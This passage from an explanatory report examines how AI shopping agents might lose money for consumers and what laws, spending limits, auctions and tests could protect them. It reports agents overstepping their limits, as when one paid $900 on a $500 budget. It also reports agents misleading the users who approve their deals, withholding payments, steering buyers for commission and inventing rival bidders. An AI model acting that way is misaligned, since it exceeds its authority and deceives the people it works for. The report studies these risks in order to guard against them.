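| EU: Digital Fairness Act | A proposal, on which the Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions |

### Why few people would claim

A buyer who does not notice a loss will not complain about it. In Project Deal, people rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's.

A buyer who does notice has little reason to file a claim. If a claim takes three hours and has a 50% chance of recovering $19, it is worth about $3 an hour on average. The buyer would also have to show what a better agent would have paid. A record of the negotiation would show that the agent disclosed its price limit, but not that the shop would have accepted $60.

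The same loss on a million purchases would total $19 million, enough to interest a regulator. Regulators that can order redress themselves are well suited to losses that are small for each person but large in total. But they can act only against a breach of the law, and an honest shop does not break the law by dealing with a careless agent.

### A duty of loyalty

Human agents such as estate agents and lawyers often owe their clients a duty of loyalty. They must put the client's interests first and may not profit secretly from the other side. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a growing debate about whether similar duties should apply to AI agents. Software cannot be sued, so in practice the duty would fall on the company that provides it.

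The duty would matter most when that company also earns money from sellers. Suppose one shop offers the bicycle for $80 and pays no commission, while another charges $95 and pays the agent's provider 10 percent. Sending the buyer to the second shop costs the buyer an extra $15 and earns the provider $9.50. Both prices are within the budget, so the buyer may never suspect anything.

Existing law covers part of this problem. A provider that makes sellers pay to be listed, or favours its own goods, may violate US antitrust or consumer law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The CMA says a deal-comparison service should disclose how it ranks results, how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. Disclosure would warn the buyer about the commission, but a duty of loyalty could require the provider to choose the $80 shop regardless of the commission. A regulator could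 look for violations by sending an agent the same request many times and changing only the commission.

A provider with a conflict of interest could also misuse what it knows. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a company uses people's data to decide what to charge them. An agent's provider may know the buyer's budget, past purchase prices and how urgently they need the bicycle. The EU proposal would ban harmful pricing based on personal profiles only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, so the rule would not protect most adults.

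When the same company's model represents both the buyer and the shop, the company cannot favour both on price. It could at least keep each side's information from the other and tell both about the arrangement.

A new duty may not be necessary. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* describes a project whose starting hypothesis is that existing law on electronic agents can address many of these challenges. A duty of loyalty would also not be sufficient, because even a perfectly loyal agent can reveal the buyer's price limit. Protecting the buyer from that would require a separate duty of competence, and courts would need a standard for how well an agent should bargain.

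### Spending limits outside the model

A bank or payment program can refuse any payment above a fixed amount, whatever the model outputs. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a case from Zhu and colleagues' experiment in which an agent with a $500 budget for a smartphone paid $900. A card with a $500 limit would have blocked the purchase. The limit has to cover total spending as well as single payments, or the agent could still exceed the budget through several smaller purchases.

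Such limits do nothing about the $99 bicycle, and they can make bargaining harder if the seller can see them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some protocols can let third parties see how far an agent's authority extends. That could help a buyer prove that an agent overstepped, but a shop that sees "up to $100" learns the most the buyer will pay. Showing the limit only to the payment processor would be safer.

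Mao and colleagues describe a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, that includes spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority. In early 2026 it was still a draft with limited use.

### Keeping the reservation price from the model

The buyer could tell the model to aim for $75 and give the $100 limit only to a separate program that blocks any deal above it. The model then could not reveal the limit or treat it as a target. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, but their experiment did not test it, because every buyer's agent was given its budget.

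The separate program should only block deals, never accept them. If it automatically accepted any price up to $100, a shop could start at $120 and lower its price slowly until the program accepted at $100.

Blocking deals can also reveal the limit. If the shop can see which proposed deals the program blocks, it can find any whole-dollar limit between $60 and $100 in at most six tries by halving the range each time. The program could make this harder by allowing only a few attempts.

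The agent will also sometimes miss deals the buyer would have wanted. If sellers' minimum prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from $60 to $100, an agent that never goes above $85 cannot buy from 37.5 percent of sellers. To make those deals, it would need to be able to ask the buyer for more money.

### Human approval

Asking the buyer to confirm a purchase can catch the wrong model of bicycle, an unexpected delivery charge or a payment that a stranger requested. It is less useful against a poor price, because a buyer with a $100 budget will see $99 and approve. Showing what other sellers charge for similar bicycles would let the buyer compare prices.

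The person also needs accurate information, and the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes misled the users who had to approve their deals. So an approval screen should take the price and terms directly from the seller's offer rather than the agent's summary.

Approving a transaction can also weaken the user's legal position. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies use confirmation prompts partly to reduce the chance that customers can cancel later, so a buyer who clicks "confirm" without reading may lose the right to undo a mistake.

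### Verified identity and payment records

Verified identity stops an impostor from giving an agent orders in its owner's name. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) notes that Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced for communication between agents, now uses signed identity cards to prevent impersonation. Verification can also make it harder for dishonest sellers to return under a new name if the system checks the person or company behind each account, but it doesn't stop a verified seller from lying about its goods.

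Records can later help establish what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant saw. The article warns that the protocol does not help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the seller delivers, protects against broken promises. It would stop a customer from withholding the last payment, which some agents did in ContractSim. In one system that Mao and colleagues describe, a separate evaluator agent decides whether the seller has delivered what it promised. An attacker who fools or controls the evaluator can take the money. Escrow also doesn't change the price, so a buyer who agreed to pay $99 still pays that amount.

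### Testing agents before release

Before selling a shopping agent, developers could train another agent to exploit it, as Piche and colleagues did in their coin game. They could check how often the shopping agent reveals its limit, what share of the surplus it gets in each role and whether it cheats honest counterparties. These tests address the bad bicycle price more directly than a spending limit does, because developers can use the results to fix how the agent bargains.

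A failed attack does not prove that an agent is safe. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after every upgrade, because a new model may bargain differently. The CMA already advises businesses to test and monitor the agents that deal with their customers, but its guidance covers compliance with consumer law and does not address whether buyers get a good price.

### Auctions that make honesty safe

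Another approach is to change the rules so that revealing a limit does no harm. In a second-price auction, buyers submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one buyer values the bicycle at $100 and another at $80, and both bid those amounts. The first buyer wins, pays $80 and gains $20.

The winning buyer could not have lowered the price by bidding less. With a bid of $90, it would still have won and paid $80, but with a bid of $75, it would have lost the bicycle and the $20 gain. Bidding too much is also a mistake. If the second buyer had bid $110, it would have won and paid $100 for something it values at $80. An agent that knows its principal's value can therefore bid that amount and needs no bargaining skill.

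This protection depends on an honest auctioneer. An auctioneer who sees the $100 bid could add a fake bid of $99, and the winner would pay $99, just like the careless agent. The auctioneer could also sell information about the bid to shops that will deal with the same buyer later. Albayaydh and Zhao propose that each bidder also submit a code that would no longer match if the bid changed. But in their design the auctioneer sees the bids before the auction closes, so it could still add a fake one.

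Buyers can also cheat the seller. If the second buyer agrees to bid $60 in return for $10 from the winner, the seller receives $20 less and each buyer is $10 better off.

An auction also needs several buyers. With one buyer and one seller, a neutral program could set a price in advance and ask each side to accept or refuse it. Both can answer honestly because their answers cannot change the price. But if the program picks $80 when the seller's minimum is $85 and the buyer's maximum is $100, they lose a sale that would have left them $15 better off in total.

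### Structured negotiation against free conversation

In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether formal rules help language models negotiate. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. The agents preferred different goods, and each valued its preferred good at 2 points a unit and the other at 1. If each took all of its preferred good, they would earn 400 points between them. Splitting both goods equally would earn 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

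The agents talked freely, followed a set format for making and accepting offers, or followed that format while a separate program checked their messages for violations. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and method, with the same model on both sides. The last two columns of the table cover only negotiations that ended in a recorded agreement.

| Model | Method | Deals reached | Average share of maximum points | Standard deviation (points as a share of the maximum) |
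|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Set format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Set format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Set format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Set format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8% |

The higher deal rates are weak evidence for the format. The software missed two agreements that Llama 3.1 8B reached in free conversation, so the model's true deal rate there was about 97 percent, and differences this small could easily be chance. The clearest benefit was that Llama 4 Scout found better trades with the format. Checking the messages made Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent but did not clearly improve the average for either model.

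The scores measure how much the two sides earned together, not how they divided it, so they do not show whether the format would protect a weak agent from a strong one. Albayaydh and Zhao also acknowledge that their program cannot catch manipulation that follows the format. For example, a seller's agent could invent a rival bidder in a valid message.

The researchers also ran second-price auctions with three bidders. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in these auctions, but an agent has to be competent enough to follow it. The bidder with the highest value won every time with both models. When that value was 90, Llama 4 Scout always bid exactly 90, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once in 30 auctions and otherwise bid anywhere from 75 to 100. Its errors did little harm because the next bidder valued the item at only 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival who bid 85.

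### Quality labels and a good basic agent

If people cannot tell that their agent bargains badly, companies could be required to disclose it. A useful label would show how much of the surplus an agent gets as a buyer and as a seller, how often it fails to close a deal, and how often it reveals private information. A single overall score would be misleading, since some models buy well and sell badly. Companies might train their agents for the published test, so the testers would need to keep changing it.

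The agent's user should see the label but the counterparty should not, because a shop that knew a buyer's agent was poorly rated could ask for a higher price.

A label is also little help to someone who cannot afford a better agent. Gilbert + Tobin quote Zhu and colleagues' concern that ordinary people will use small models on their own devices while large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud. Guaranteeing everyone a competent basic agent would reduce that gap. Such an agent could compare prices, keep its user's spending limit private and refuse to exceed it, though a merchant's stronger agent might still negotiate better terms in a long negotiation.

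People also need platforms to let them use their agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate that would require certain platforms to admit users' authorised agents on the same terms as the users themselves. Buyers could then bring an independent agent to a marketplace instead of relying on the marketplace's. The bill would not provide good agents or pay for them. Marketplaces might offer basic agents for free, but they earn money from sellers, so buyers would need protection from that conflict of interest too.
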